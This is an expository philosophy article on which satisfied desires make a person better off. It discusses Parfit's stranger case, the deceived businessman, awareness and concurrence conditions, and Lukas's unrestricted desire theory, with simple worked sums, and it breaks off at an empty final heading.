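# Remote desires and well-being: which satisfied desires make a person better off

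## What a desire theory of well-being says

In moral philosophy, desire theories of well-being hold that a person's life goes better when what they want comes about, and worse when it does not. Welfare economists often take a theory of this kind for granted. Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, notes that many people regard it as the leading account, especially utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being. But people also want strangers to recover and distant wars to end, and it is hard to believe that they become better off every time such a wish comes true. A remote desire is one whose object seems too far from the person's life for its satisfaction to benefit them. The scope problem is how to determine, on principle, which desires bear on well-being.

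### Well-being and the theories of it

Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare, self-interest or prudential value, is how well a life goes for the person living it. It is narrower than the idea of a good life, since an admirable life can go badly for the person who leads it. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood gives the example of Korva, a student who loves meat and becomes convinced (correctly, the example stipulates) that buying it from factory farms is wrong. If she gives it up, she enjoys her meals less, grows apart from her friends and neglects her health. If she carries on, she rarely thinks about the matter again. Giving it up makes her life morally better than carrying on would, but worse for her. The distinction also matters for remote desires, such as wanting a stranger to recover. The desire is kind and the recovery is a good thing, but the person who wanted it may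 or may not be better off as a result.

Well-being here covers only what is good for a person in itself. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives wealth as an example of something that is good only as a means to other things. Heathwood's test for the difference is to imagine that someone gets the thing without any of its usual effects, and to ask whether it still seems good for them. Winning the lottery is good only as a means, because a winner who loses all the money in a foolish investment has gained nothing. Applied to remote desires, the test excludes any benefit that comes from later effects. For example, a stranger who recovers might become a surgeon and one day operate on the person who wished them well. Every theory of well-being can recognise that benefit. The scope problem is about whether satisfying the desire is good for the person apart from such effects.

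In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into three families. According to hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or the development of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. This division is now standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

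Part of the case for desire theories is a suspicion of theories that list certain things as good for people regardless of their attitudes. Heathwood imagines Henry, who reads that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life. Henry works through a textbook on insects and finds that he does not care about any of it and never will. If knowledge is good for him anyway, he is better off. Desire theorists doubt this because they think whatever is good for a person must connect with something the person wants.

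### Desire, strength and satisfaction

People say they want things like tea or a job. Philosophers usually restate the object of a desire as a proposition, which is either true or false and can be expressed by a clause beginning with "that". Nora, who wants tea, wants it to be the case that she has tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the main accounts of desire in this form. On the most widely held account, to desire *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring *p* about. Rival accounts appeal instead to taking pleasure in its seeming that *p*, or to *p*'s appearing good. Some philosophers doubt that desires have propositional content. William Lycan, in *In What Sense is Desire a Propositional Attitude?*, agrees with them that the content of a desire works differently from the content of a belief, but concludes that it is still propositional.

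The action-based account of desire has trouble with remote desires that no action could satisfy. Someone might want pi to be a rational number, for example, or want never to have been born. Some defenders of the account reply that these are wishes, not true desires. If they are right, a desire theory of well-being doesn't need to address a few of the stranger examples. The central examples still count as desires, because a person who wants a sick stranger to recover would presumably help if they could.

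According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the person desires it to be. This definition doesn't require the person to feel satisfied or to find out. In *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, Mark Lukas (2010) gives the example of his own desire that people in the 29th century flourish. On his view, that desire is already either satisfied or frustrated, depending on what will happen then, and he has no idea which. A person can also feel thoroughly satisfied when their desire is not, because they falsely believe they have what they want.

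Lukas holds that what is good for a person is the combination of wanting *p* and *p*'s being the case, not *p* alone. So a desire theorist who counts remote desires does not have to hold that a stranger's cure is by itself good for someone on the other side of the world who wants the stranger cured, only that the cure and the desire together are good for that person.

According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most or all desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire benefits a person more, and frustrating it harms them more. They agree less about whether it also matters how long the person has had the desire.

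### Adding up a life

Lukas states the simplest desire theory in three theses. First, every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad. Second, the size of the good or the bad equals the strength of the desire. Third, the value of a life, or of any part of one, is the sum of all these goods and bads. Let *s* stand for the strength of a desire, and let *v* be +1 if the desire is satisfied and −1 if it is frustrated. For a person with *n* desires, well-being *W* is then:

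*W* = *v*₁*s*₁ + *v*₂*s*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*s*ₙ

Lukas considers a man who for years wanted, with a strength of 10, to retire to Florida, and who now wants, with a strength of 1, to live somewhere else. If he moves to Florida, the total is 10 − 1 = 9. If he stays away, it is 1 − 10 = −9. The theory therefore implies that he would be better off in Florida, which seems cruel. Lukas thinks the problem is that the example leaves out the man's reasons for changing his mind. A real man would have some, such as the heat, the alligators or the distance from his family. Those reasons would give him further desires, many of which the move would also frustrate.

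The calculation assumes that strengths are comparable, but Parfit, who had earlier described a "Summative" version of the theory along these lines, pointed out that the choice of unit makes no difference to the result. If every strength doubles, so does every total, and the ranking of lives stays the same.

Some desire theorists ask which life, taken as a whole, the person would most want to lead, instead of adding up satisfied desires. Parfit found this approach more plausible because of a case he imagined, in which an addict wakes each morning with a very strong desire for a drug, always has a supply, and gets neither pleasure nor pain from taking it. Each injection raises the sum, but hardly anyone would want such a life. The sum is still easier to use here, and a theorist who prefers the whole-life approach also has to decide which desires to consider.

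Adding up satisfactions and frustrations answers many apparent counterexamples. Heathwood describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware of a newly developed allergy to cherries. If the desire for the pie has a strength of 4, and eating it frustrates a desire not to feel sick, with a strength of 6, and a desire to go hiking, with a strength of 3, the total is 4 − 6 − 3 = −5. A desire theorist can therefore allow that the slice was good in itself for the eater and still hold that eating it was a mistake. This reply does not work for remote desires. When a stranger recovers far away and the well-wisher never hears about it, the recovery does not affect the well-wisher's other desires, so no later frustration cancels the gain.

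Anyone who wants that gain out of the total therefore has to restrict the theory. Most desire theorists accept one restriction already, which is to count only desires for things for their own sake. Heathwood's example is a woman who wants snow in the mountains purely so that the skiing will be good, and who then has to cancel her trip. The snow falls and does her no good at all. Philosophers usually state a restriction in words, as a condition that a desire must meet, but it is easy to write it into the sum. Multiply each term by a relevance factor *r*, a number between 0 and 1:

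*W* = *r*₁*v*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*v*₂*s*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*v*ₙ*s*ₙ

The factor *r* is a notational aid for comparing theories and does not appear in Lukas's formulation. On his theory, *r* is 1 for every desire. On a theory that counts only some desires, *r* is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Values in between allow for the view that remoteness is a matter of degree.

The relevance factor can determine whether a person's total is positive or negative. Suppose a woman wants a promotion with a strength of 5 and does not get it. She also wants a sick stranger to recover, with a strength of 6, and the stranger recovers without her ever hearing of it. The promotion is fully relevant. If the stranger's recovery is fully relevant too, her total is −5 + 6 = 1, and on balance she has done slightly well. If the recovery is irrelevant, its factor is zero and her total is −5. At a factor of one half the total is −2,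 and it becomes positive only when the factor exceeds five sixths. A factor of zero also means that her life would have gone no worse if the stranger had died.

A desire's relevance to well-being is separate from its strength. The woman may sincerely want the recovery more than the promotion, and a theorist can accept this but still deny that the recovery makes any difference to how well her own life goes.

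### The deceived businessman

One quick way to exclude remote desires is to count only people's desires about what their own experiences are like. Parfit called this kind of theory Preference-Hedonism. Many theorists wanted a theory that counts other desires too, and they often cite the case of the deceived businessman.

Lukas credits the case to Thomas Nagel. Nagel's *Death* (1970) contains the idea but doesn't mention a businessman. It describes a man whose friends betray him, and whom people despise while treating him politely to his face. Dan Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, traces the fuller story to Shelly Kagan's book *Normative Ethics* (1998). In Kagan's version, two successful businessmen had exactly the same experiences, and both died believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a thriving business and the respect of their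 community. The first man's beliefs were true, but the second man's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him for their own ends, and his partner had stolen so much from the business that it was about to go bankrupt.

If only experience matters, the two men did equally well. Most people think the deceived man had the worse life, and a desire theory can explain why. Both men wanted real love and respect, not just the impression of them. Suppose the strengths of each man's four desires add up to 30. The first man scores 30 and the deceived man scores −30, even though their lives felt the same.

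A hedonist might answer that deception is bad because people suffer when they discover it. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, not the other way round. If the discovery were the only thing that made betrayal bad, their unhappiness would seem unreasonable.

Weijers thinks the case proves much less than its users suppose. The undeceived life offers the same experiences and something more, so anyone who is not completely certain that only experience matters should choose it as a precaution. The story is also hard to believe, since an unloving wife's hugs would surely be less tender, and readers cannot ignore a deception that they know about and the businessman does not. Weijers proposes a different comparison. Jenny, an atheist, never learns that her husband Fred has secretly become religious. His new faith leads him to put more effort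 into the marriage, and she is happier as a result. It is much harder to say whether she would have been better off with an honest Fred and a more ordinary marriage.

These objections weaken the businessman example as a refutation of hedonism. They do less to weaken the more modest thought behind the desire theory, that unfelt deception might be bad for a person at all. Someone who picks the undeceived life to be safe already takes that possibility seriously. The theory also does not require Jenny to be worse off overall. Her desire for an honest husband is unsatisfied, but several of her other desires are better satisfied than they would otherwise have been, so she could be better or worse off on balance.

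The real feelings of the businessman's wife count because satisfaction depends on how the world is, not on how it seems to him. This creates a problem, because the same is true of any other desire about the world. The examples Lukas collects include a wish that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, a wish that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, and Parfit's wish that a sick stranger be cured. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, called this breadth both the attraction of the desire account and its greatest flaw. Setting the relevance factor at zero for everything outside a person's awareness would remove all three wishes from the sum, but, as Lukas points out against theories of that kind, it would also remove the businessman's desire about his wife's real feelings.

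## The stranger on the train and what the case tests

Parfit gives the best-known objection to what he calls the Unrestricted Desire-Fulfilment Theory, which counts every satisfied desire as making a person's life go better. He imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later does, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears about it. According to the theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

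### The text of the case and its companions

Philosophers usually call this the case of the stranger on the train. As Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Parfit doesn't mention a train when he raises the objection on page 494 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The train comes from page 151, in Part Two, where the stranger is a woman with no illness. She describes her life's ambitions and her hopes and fears about achieving them, and by the end of the journey Parfit strongly wants her to succeed.

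Parfit uses the woman to show that some desires are conditional on their own persistence and others are not. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if they still feel like it then. Parfit's desire for the woman's success has no such condition, even though he knows that he will never see her again. In some printings he adds that he knows the desire will not last. On page 157 he returns to her and says that he will lose the desire without deciding that her success matters less.

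Later writers often merge the two passages. For instance, Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, puts a sick stranger on the train. The merger is harmless for most purposes, but it can add an assumption about whether the desire lasts. Parfit expects to stop caring about the woman, whereas he never says whether he will keep his desire about the sick stranger.

James Griffin's example also involves a stranger on a train, and it appears in a book whose manuscript Parfit had seen while writing his own. Griffin listens to a man's ambitions, wants him to succeed and never hears of him again. In the passage that Lukas quotes, Griffin adds that Leonardo da Vinci wanted humans to fly, a desire that the Wright brothers fulfilled centuries later. If that benefited Leonardo, welfare would have to include the desires of the dead, which Griffin took as a sign that the account had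 gone badly wrong. Shelly Kagan, who thinks that a benefit must change something in the person's body or mind, contributed the example of wishing that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. Barrett updates an example from L. W. Sumner, using the wish that the war in Ukraine ends.

The differences between these cases matter later. Leonardo was long dead when his wish came true, and nobody will ever count the atoms. If the war ended, millions of people who want it to end would hear the news within hours and would still want it then.

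### The argument in two premises

Lukas turns Parfit's example into a short argument against the unrestricted theory:

1. If the unrestricted theory is true, then satisfying Parfit's desire about the stranger would be good in itself for Parfit, and frustrating it would be bad in itself for him.
2. Satisfying that desire would not be good in itself for Parfit, and frustrating it would not be bad in itself for him.

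It follows that the unrestricted theory is false. The argument is valid, and the first premise only spells out the theory. If Parfit's desire has a strength of 6, the theory gives him +6 if the stranger recovers and −6 if the stranger dies, a difference of 12 in how well his own life goes. Anyone who accepts the second premise thinks the difference is zero.

Barrett distinguishes three ways to respond. The first is to give up the desire theory. The second is to deny the second premise and accept that the recovery benefits Parfit, as Lukas does. The third is to keep a desire theory but count fewer desires. Most of the literature takes the third approach, but Heathwood wrote in 2020 that the problem still had no generally accepted solution.

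Lukas fills in the story so that the desire looks as irrelevant as possible. In this version, Parfit's desire is mild, and he soon forgets it. He never wants to help with the cure, to gain from it or to find out about it. The recovery has no effect on him and takes place long after his death. These details make the second premise easier to accept, but they make it harder to say why it is true. The recovery may fail to benefit Parfit because it happens to someone else, because he never knows of it, because he has stopped wanting it, or because he is dead. Each explanation would support a different restriction on the theory, so a philosopher who wants to repair the theory needs cases that separate these explanations.

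### Varying the case

Parfit's original story allows three explanations of why the stranger's recovery would not make him better off: his desire is not about himself, he never learns of the recovery, and he may no longer want it by the time it happens.

Barrett removes the second and third of these. Suppose the well-wisher has kept wanting the recovery for many years since the one meeting, and the news arrives as soon as the stranger is well. It still doesn't seem to Barrett that satisfying the desire has made the well-wisher better off. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, has the opposite intuition. He thinks people become better off when they learn that the stranger has recovered, or even that the number of atoms is prime, and he points to the relief or satisfaction they would feel.

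Since nearly every theory can count the relief as a benefit, the disagreement is about whether the recovery adds anything beyond it. One way to test this is to compare two people who have each wanted some stranger's recovery for years. Both receive a letter saying that the stranger has recovered, and they feel equally relieved. The first person's letter is true, but the second's is a clerical error, and the stranger it describes is dead. Suppose each desire for a stranger's recovery has a strength of 6, and the relief satisfies a desire to stop worrying, with a strength of 2. If desires about strangers don't count, both people score 2. If they count whenever the person knows that they are satisfied, the first scores 6 + 2 = 8, and the second still scores 2, assuming that an unsatisfied desire does no harm if nobody notices it.

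Forrester must say that the first person is better off than the second, because he holds that a desire benefits someone only if it is really satisfied. But the relief he appeals to cannot show this, since the second person feels it too. Once the relief is set aside, it seems more natural to judge, as Barrett does, that the first person has been luckier in their correspondence and that the real difference between the cases is a difference for the strangers.

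In the next variation, the person still doesn't know that the desire has been satisfied, but the desire concerns his own life rather than a stranger's. Forrester describes an author who works for years on a manuscript under a repressive regime and wants above all to publish it. A confidant smuggles it abroad, where it is published and admired, but the author never learns of its success. Forrester thinks the author gains nothing, and he explains both cases by the person's ignorance. Others would disagree about the author. Lukas cites Joel Feinberg's example of a libel spread among people whose good opinion the victim values. The victim never finds out, but Feinberg thinks the libel is still an injury to the victim. If he is right, an event can affect a person's well-being without the person knowing about it.

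Parfit gives an example of the third feature. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would still want it later. He then lost the desire. If he had written poems anyway, he might have satisfied an old desire about his own life, and he would have known it. Parfit asks whether the old desire gave him a reason to write poems, and he expects most people to find it hard to believe that it did. His question is about reasons for action, but it is just as hard to believe that the poems would have benefited him by satisfying a desire he had lost.

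| Case | Is the object about the person's own life? | Does the person know? | Does the person still want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's sick stranger | No | No | Not stated |
| Barrett's version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forrester's author | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parfit's abandoned wish to be a poet | Yes | Yes | No |

Hasko von Kriegstein varies the stranger case in another way, by how much the person does to bring the recovery about.

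### Awareness and concurrence

The awareness condition requires a person to know of a satisfied desire in order to benefit from it. In Forrester's version, someone who wants *p* benefits at a given time only if they are aware at that time both that *p* is the case and that they want it. Awareness here is conscious knowledge, so a lucky guess would not be enough. Forrester supports the condition with the extreme case of someone who has everything they want but is miserable every day because they believe all their desires are frustrated. Without some such condition, a desire theorist seems forced to say that this person's life is going perfectly. A desire theorist who accepts the condition can still rank the undeceived businessman above the deceived one, because only the undeceived man has the love he wants and knows that he has it.

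A rival explanation doesn't need the condition. People who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it, so an unnoticed success leaves a second desire frustrated. In a preprint of *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester argues that this gives the wrong totals. Suppose Parfit wants the stranger to recover and wants to know about it, each with a strength of 6, but no news reaches him. If the stranger recovers, Parfit scores 6 − 6 = 0, which looks right. If the stranger dies, Parfit scores −6 − 6 = −12. The unnoticed recovery therefore still makes a difference of 12 to him, just as it would if he had no desire to know. Forrester makes the same point with two duplicates of Parfit, one in a universe with a prime number of atoms and one in a universe without.

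The concurrence condition is the requirement that the person still has the desire when its object comes about. The preprint contrasts it with three other answers to the question of when a satisfied desire benefits someone. One is that the benefit comes whenever the object obtains, and another is that it comes whenever the person has the desire. On the remaining view, which Eden Lin defends, the benefit can begin once both have occurred, even if they never overlap. Forrester's main argument for concurrence starts from the idea that the size of a benefit at a time *t* should match the strength of the desire at that time:

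*b*(*t*) = *s*(*t*)

Once someone loses a desire, its strength is zero. If Parfit's wish that the woman on the train succeed has faded from 6 to 0 before she does, her success doesn't benefit him. The dead have no desires, so Leonardo doesn't benefit from the Wright brothers' flight either. Forrester counts this as an advantage, although a philosopher who believes in posthumous benefits would call it a disadvantage.

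Forrester requires both conditions to be met at the same time. He imagines a person who wants a friend to be promoted. The friend gets the promotion but doesn't mention it. The two then quarrel so badly that the person stops caring about the friend's career. The person learns of the promotion only years later. Because this person never wanted the promotion while knowing it had happened, Forrester concludes that they never benefited from it.

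Neither condition settles the question of scope. Throughout their adult life, someone could want the number of atoms to be prime, and it could be prime the whole time. The concurrence condition would then be met every day, although the wish is as remote as any in the literature. The awareness condition excludes the wish, but only because nobody can count the atoms. If a reliable oracle revealed that the number was prime, that condition would be met too, and it would still be doubtful that the person had gained anything except the pleasure of hearing it. The conditions also exclude desires that are not remote, such as the author's wish to publish his book.

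Barrett therefore treats the two conditions as answers to a separate question, about what has to happen for a relevant desire to benefit the person. If a restriction of scope depends on what a desire is about, a wish for a stranger's recovery keeps the same relevance factor *r* throughout. The awareness condition would change *r* from 0 to 1 on the day the letter arrives. A theorist who restricts scope can also accept both conditions, only one, or neither.

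Forrester, however, thinks the awareness condition can replace the restriction to desires about one's own life, which he regards as vague in borderline cases. Whether it can do so depends on the case of the informed well-wisher. If the true letter makes its reader better off than the false one, the awareness condition may be the only restriction needed to handle the stranger case.

### Remote desires and pointless desires

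Another familiar objection to desire theories is easy to confuse with the one about strangers. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass in various lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could have made great progress in applied mathematics, but prefers counting grass. His desire is about his own life, he knows that he is satisfying it, and he never stops having it. People doubt that satisfying it does him much good because the counting seems worthless.

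Barrett gives more examples of worthless desires, including Richard Kraut's example of wanting to knock down as many icicles as possible. Someone might also want to have exactly 92 friends. How many friends a person has clearly bears on their own life, but there is no point in aiming for that number. By contrast, the stranger's recovery is well worth wanting but seems to do nothing for the person who wants it. The wish about the atoms is a poor test of scope because it is both remote and pointless, and a reader may deny that it benefits anyone simply because it is a silly thing to want. The sick stranger and the war in Ukraine are better tests because the desires about them are not silly.

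The usual remedy for foolish desires is to count only informed ones. Griffin examined it in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), using Richard Brandt's standard that a desire is informed if the person would still have it while aware of all the relevant facts and making no logical error. Griffin thinks the grass-counter could pass, because he may freely admit that nobody is interested in his results and that they have no use. Griffin then considers a stricter standard, on which the person must have formed the desire with a proper appreciation of what its object is like. That would probably exclude the grass-counting, and Lukas suggests that it might also exclude the wish about Napoleon's favourite colour.

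Remote desires meet even the stricter standard. Griffin wants the people of the twenty-fifth century to flourish, and he thinks any moderately decent person would want the same. Better information removes a desire by revealing that its object is not worth wanting, but a stranger's recovery is worth wanting. Someone who understood the disease better might want the recovery even more. If the desire's strength rose from 6 to 8, a theory that counted every informed desire would imply that the recovery benefited the well-wisher more.

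Griffin's solution is to list the things that make a life better, such as happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations. The flourishing of people in the twenty-fifth century does not fall under any of these headings, so it does not benefit him. He gets the answer he wants but gives up the desire theory, because what benefits a person then depends on what belongs on the list. A philosopher who wants to keep the desire theory has to exclude the stranger's recovery in some other way, while allowing that it was sensible to want it.

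## The view that every satisfied desire counts

Lukas leaves the desire theory unrestricted and accepts that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit, though he admits that this sounds absurd. He argues that the disadvantages of restricting the theory outweigh the advantages. He also tries to explain why people would think the recovery does nothing for Parfit even if it does him a little good.

### What a restriction would cost

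The main attraction of the unrestricted theory is its breadth. Besides the deceived businessman, Lukas borrows Joel Feinberg's example of Judy, who spends thirty years building up an institution, partly for the good it does and partly for her own glory. A month before her death, it collapses and she is disgraced. Her friends hide this from her, and she never finds out. The collapse plausibly made her life worse, and the unrestricted theory can explain why without a further principle, since the collapse frustrated her strongest desires.

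An awareness condition would rule out this explanation. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) adds a pair of cases in which nobody is deceived. Two businessmen want love and respect, and both suspend judgement about whether they have it. Only one of them has it, and he seems better off. But the two would be equally well off if a desire mattered only when the person had a view about whether it was satisfied.

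Lukas also gives two examples of desires about the past. In one, a man learns that Soviet soldiers abducted his grandfather's sister during the Second World War, and he hopes that they did not torture and kill her. In the other, a man who won a school table-tennis championship hopes that nobody rigged it in his favour. Lukas thinks both men's lives go better if things were as they hope. The concurrence condition seems to exclude both desires, because the events were over before either man had the desire.

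The second example is stronger than the first, because the championship is part of the second man's own life. The great-aunt's fate is about as far from the first man's life as the stranger's recovery is from Parfit's, so someone who doubts that the recovery benefits Parfit could also doubt that the first man benefits. The examples therefore count against requiring awareness or concurrence, but they don't show that every restriction fails. Lukas has separate objections to other restrictions, including the proposal to count only a person's central ends, and he sets aside the complaint that desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible.

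### Wanting something and getting it

On Lukas's theory, what is good for Parfit is the combination of his desire for the stranger's recovery and the recovery itself. A natural objection is that the recovery cannot benefit Parfit because it has nothing to do with him. Lukas agrees that this is true of the recovery alone, which doesn't entail anything about what Parfit thinks, feels or does, or even that he exists. But the combination cannot obtain unless Parfit exists at some time and has the desire. Its value depends on its own properties, so Lukas thinks it would be a mistake to infer that the combination is worthless to Parfit because one part of it does not involve him.

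This answers one bad argument, but it doesn't show that the combination is good for Parfit. Suppose he had merely guessed that the stranger would recover. The combination of his guess and the recovery would involve him just as much, yet few people would think that guessing correctly had made his life better. The desire theorist has to explain why wanting is different from guessing, and the fact that the combination includes Parfit doesn't explain the difference.

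In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) calls Lukas's position the "combo view" and contrasts it with the "object view", on which the thing desired is itself good for the person. In his example, Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner but may be indifferent to the more complicated fact that she wants to meet him and does. If that fact is good for her anyway, the theory becomes an objective list with desire satisfaction as its only item. This is awkward for anyone who became a desire theorist because they doubted that things could be good for people regardless of their attitudes.

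Van Weelden therefore prefers the object view. On that view, however, the stranger's cure is itself good for Parfit, the odd-sounding claim Lukas wanted to avoid. Parfit is equally well off on both views. If his desire has a strength of 6, he gains 6 either way.

If wanting something and getting it is good, it also seems possible to benefit people by giving them new desires for things that are already true. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, discusses Christoph Fehige's example of Kate. Someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. It is hard to believe that this does her a favour. On the unrestricted theory, the paint isn't even necessary, because a pill could make Kate want a thousand distant trees to be the colours they already are. If each desire had a strength of 1, her total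 would rise by 1,000.

On the other hand, Dietz notes that introducing a friend to a dish or a hobby they come to love plausibly benefits them, even though they had no desire for it before. But the friend eats the dish and enjoys it, whereas the only change in Kate's life is that she acquires some wishes. A desire theorist who excludes remote desires can accept that the friend benefits and deny that Kate does, while Lukas has to accept that both benefit.

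### Must a benefit change the person?

Kagan gives a more principled reason for denying that the recovery benefits Parfit. His argument, in "The Limits of Well-Being" (1992), depends on the idea of an intrinsic property, which is a property that something has because of how it is in itself and not because of its relations to other things. A person's height is intrinsic in this sense, but being taller than a neighbour is not. As Lukas presents it, the argument runs as follows:

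1. To increase someone's well-being is to give that person an intrinsic benefit.
2. An intrinsic benefit to a person must change the person's intrinsic properties.
3. A person is just a body and a mind.
4. Therefore, a person's well-being cannot change unless their body or mind changes.

When the stranger recovers, Parfit's wish comes true, but his own body and mind stay as they were. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, a change in what is true of a thing without any real change in the thing. Lukas gives the example of two possible worlds that differ by a single atom outside his body. The number of atoms is prime in world A but not in world B, and he wants it to be prime in both. The unrestricted theory implies that his life goes better in A, although he is exactly the same in both worlds.

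Kagan admits he has no argument for the central idea but finds it overwhelmingly plausible. The blog post *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005) quotes his remark that without some intrinsic difference in the person "there would be nothing in it for him". According to a later note on the post, the argument equivocates between different senses of "affecting" someone. Feinberg's undiscovered libel, for example, affects its victim only in the sense that it damages something the victim cares about. The second premise is obvious only if "affecting" someone means changing them physically or mentally.

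Kagan's argument also rules out more than most philosophers who want to exclude remote desires would accept. The two businessmen in his later example have the same experiences, and their bodies could easily be the same too. The argument would then imply that they are equally well off. A desire theorist who uses it against the wish about the stranger therefore cannot hold that the deceived businessman is worse off for being unloved.

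Lukas replies by distinguishing a person from that person's life. A person is probably a physical object, while a life is more like an event. He accepts that well-being depends on intrinsic properties, but he thinks the relevant ones are those of the life. He asks the reader to imagine an exact duplicate of themselves who is the only inhabitant of another world. The duplicate has all the reader's intrinsic properties but a very different life, because the duplicate has no children, reads no books and lives in no country.

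It follows that some relations between a person and the world are part of the intrinsic character of the person's life. Lukas gives the example of being in St. Louis, which a thorough biographer would include. He thinks a full account of a life would also include what the person believed and whether it was true, and what the person wanted and whether it came about. If so, his life in world A has an intrinsic property that his life in world B lacks, because he has a satisfied desire about the atoms only in A.

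The reply seems to allow a great many relations to count as part of a life, and Lukas concedes that he cannot say exactly which ones do. If wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, when it is prime, is an intrinsic property of a life, it is hard to see why living in such a universe without caring about the number is not one too. The biographer test might exclude living in such a universe, but it might also exclude the satisfied wish. A biographer would probably mention Lukas's odd interest in prime numbers, but would be unlikely to think the book incomplete without a count of the atoms.

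Lukas can allow many such properties without holding that they all affect well-being. A false belief about a distant star might change the character of a life without making it any worse. His reply needs to show only that a difference in well-being can come with some intrinsic difference in the life, and it succeeds if his account of lives is right. But on that account, the requirement of an intrinsic difference excludes almost nothing. The desire theory still has to determine which differences matter, and the dispute is about whether it is right to include remote desires.

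As Lukas and *Welfare and the Good Life* both point out, Kagan himself raises the possibility, in a footnote, that a person's being well off is different from the person's life going well. He also suggests that if well-being is confined to body and mind, it may be less important than people suppose, and that goods outside the person may often be more worth pursuing. On this view, someone could agree with Lukas that the deceived businessman's life goes worse and still deny that the man is worse off. The distinction helps less with the stranger, because Parfit's complaint was that the recovery does not make his *life* go better, and that is just as plausible when the question is about lives rather than persons.

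### Why a small benefit might look like no benefit

Lukas therefore needs to explain why so many people think the recovery makes no difference to Parfit. He guesses that a person might have millions or billions of desires over a lifetime. Most of them, and most of the strongest, are about the person's own immediate concerns. Even Roger Federer, who has far more desires about tennis than most people, wants to keep breathing and to get the sun out of his eyes. Lukas pictures a person's desires as a sphere with a dense core of desires about oneself. Desires about family, friends and work are further out, and near the edge there may be a single desire about a stranger.

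Lukas thinks that when people imagine being in Parfit's place, they notice that the stranger's recovery would not help them get any of the things they care about most, and they conclude that it would not benefit them at all. They should conclude only that the benefit is negligible. If a life contains a million satisfied desires with an average strength of 3, they contribute 3,000,000 to the total. A recovery that adds 6 increases the total by 0.0002 per cent, which would be easy to mistake for nothing. Lukas argues that the recovery should add something because Parfit cares whether the stranger recovers.

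But people notice many benefits that are just as small. One of Lukas's own examples of an everyday desire is wanting to scratch an itchy ear. With a strength of 1, it would add even less than the recovery, yet it seems obvious that scratching the ear does the person a tiny bit of good. If people can detect a benefit that small, size cannot be the whole reason they find no benefit in the recovery. Lukas could say that the itch is different because scratching it brings relief. That may be true, but then people are responding to something other than the strength of the desire.

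Lukas also describes the desire as mild, while in Parfit's text it is strong. Yu points out that there could be many such desires. Parfit might enjoy meeting strangers, form a strong desire about each one's life, and never see any of them again. If all these desires are satisfied, Lukas must conclude that Parfit has benefited a great deal, and this still seems wrong.

### Desires that have passed

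In Lukas's version of the story, Parfit has also forgotten the stranger by the time of the recovery, so the theory has to count a desire he no longer has. Lukas defends this with the example of the man who no longer wants to retire to Florida, but for whom moving there still has a net value of 9.

That figure is for the man's whole life. Lukas also allows the value of part of a life to be worked out from the desires that the person has during that part. In retirement, the man has only the desire to live elsewhere, with its strength of 1, so these years score −1 if he moves and +1 if he doesn't:

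| | Whole life | Retirement only |
|---|---|---|
| He moves to Florida | 10 − 1 = 9 | −1 |
| He lives elsewhere | 1 − 10 = −9 | +1 |

Lukas thinks people judge such cases by the second column because, when they try to do what is best for someone, they usually want to improve the rest of that person's life. This would explain why it seems cruel to send the man to Florida even if it would improve his life as a whole.

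His other reply is that a real man's change of mind would bring further desires with it. Suppose the man wants to be near his family with a strength of 6, to avoid the heat with a strength of 4 and to avoid alligators with a strength of 2. Moving to Florida then gives 10 − 1 − 6 − 4 − 2 = −3, so he is better off elsewhere on either measure. But this result depends on the numbers chosen. If the old desire had a strength of 20, the total would be 7, and the theory would again imply that he is better off in Florida.

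Lukas accepts results of this kind. He discusses Richard Brandt's example of a sceptic who for most of his life wants no priest called to his deathbed, but asks for one when he is dying. If the earlier desire was strong enough, Lukas's theory implies that the man's life as a whole would be better if he were refused. Lukas adds that it would be cruel to spoil a dying man's last moments for the sake of a somewhat better life overall. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on their 40th birthday but is strongly averse to it when the day comes. He suggests that it may be in the person's interest to stay on the ground, however strong and long-lasting the old desire was. If that is right, the old desire shouldn't count at all, so the explanation can't be that the aversion outweighs it.

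The distinction between a whole life and its later parts might explain some of the intuition about the stranger. If Parfit has forgotten his wish, its satisfaction does nothing for his current well-being, and people may conclude that it doesn't benefit him at all. But the distinction doesn't apply if he never stops wanting the stranger to recover. And unlike the retired man, he has no new desires that the recovery would frustrate.

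### Hidden desires

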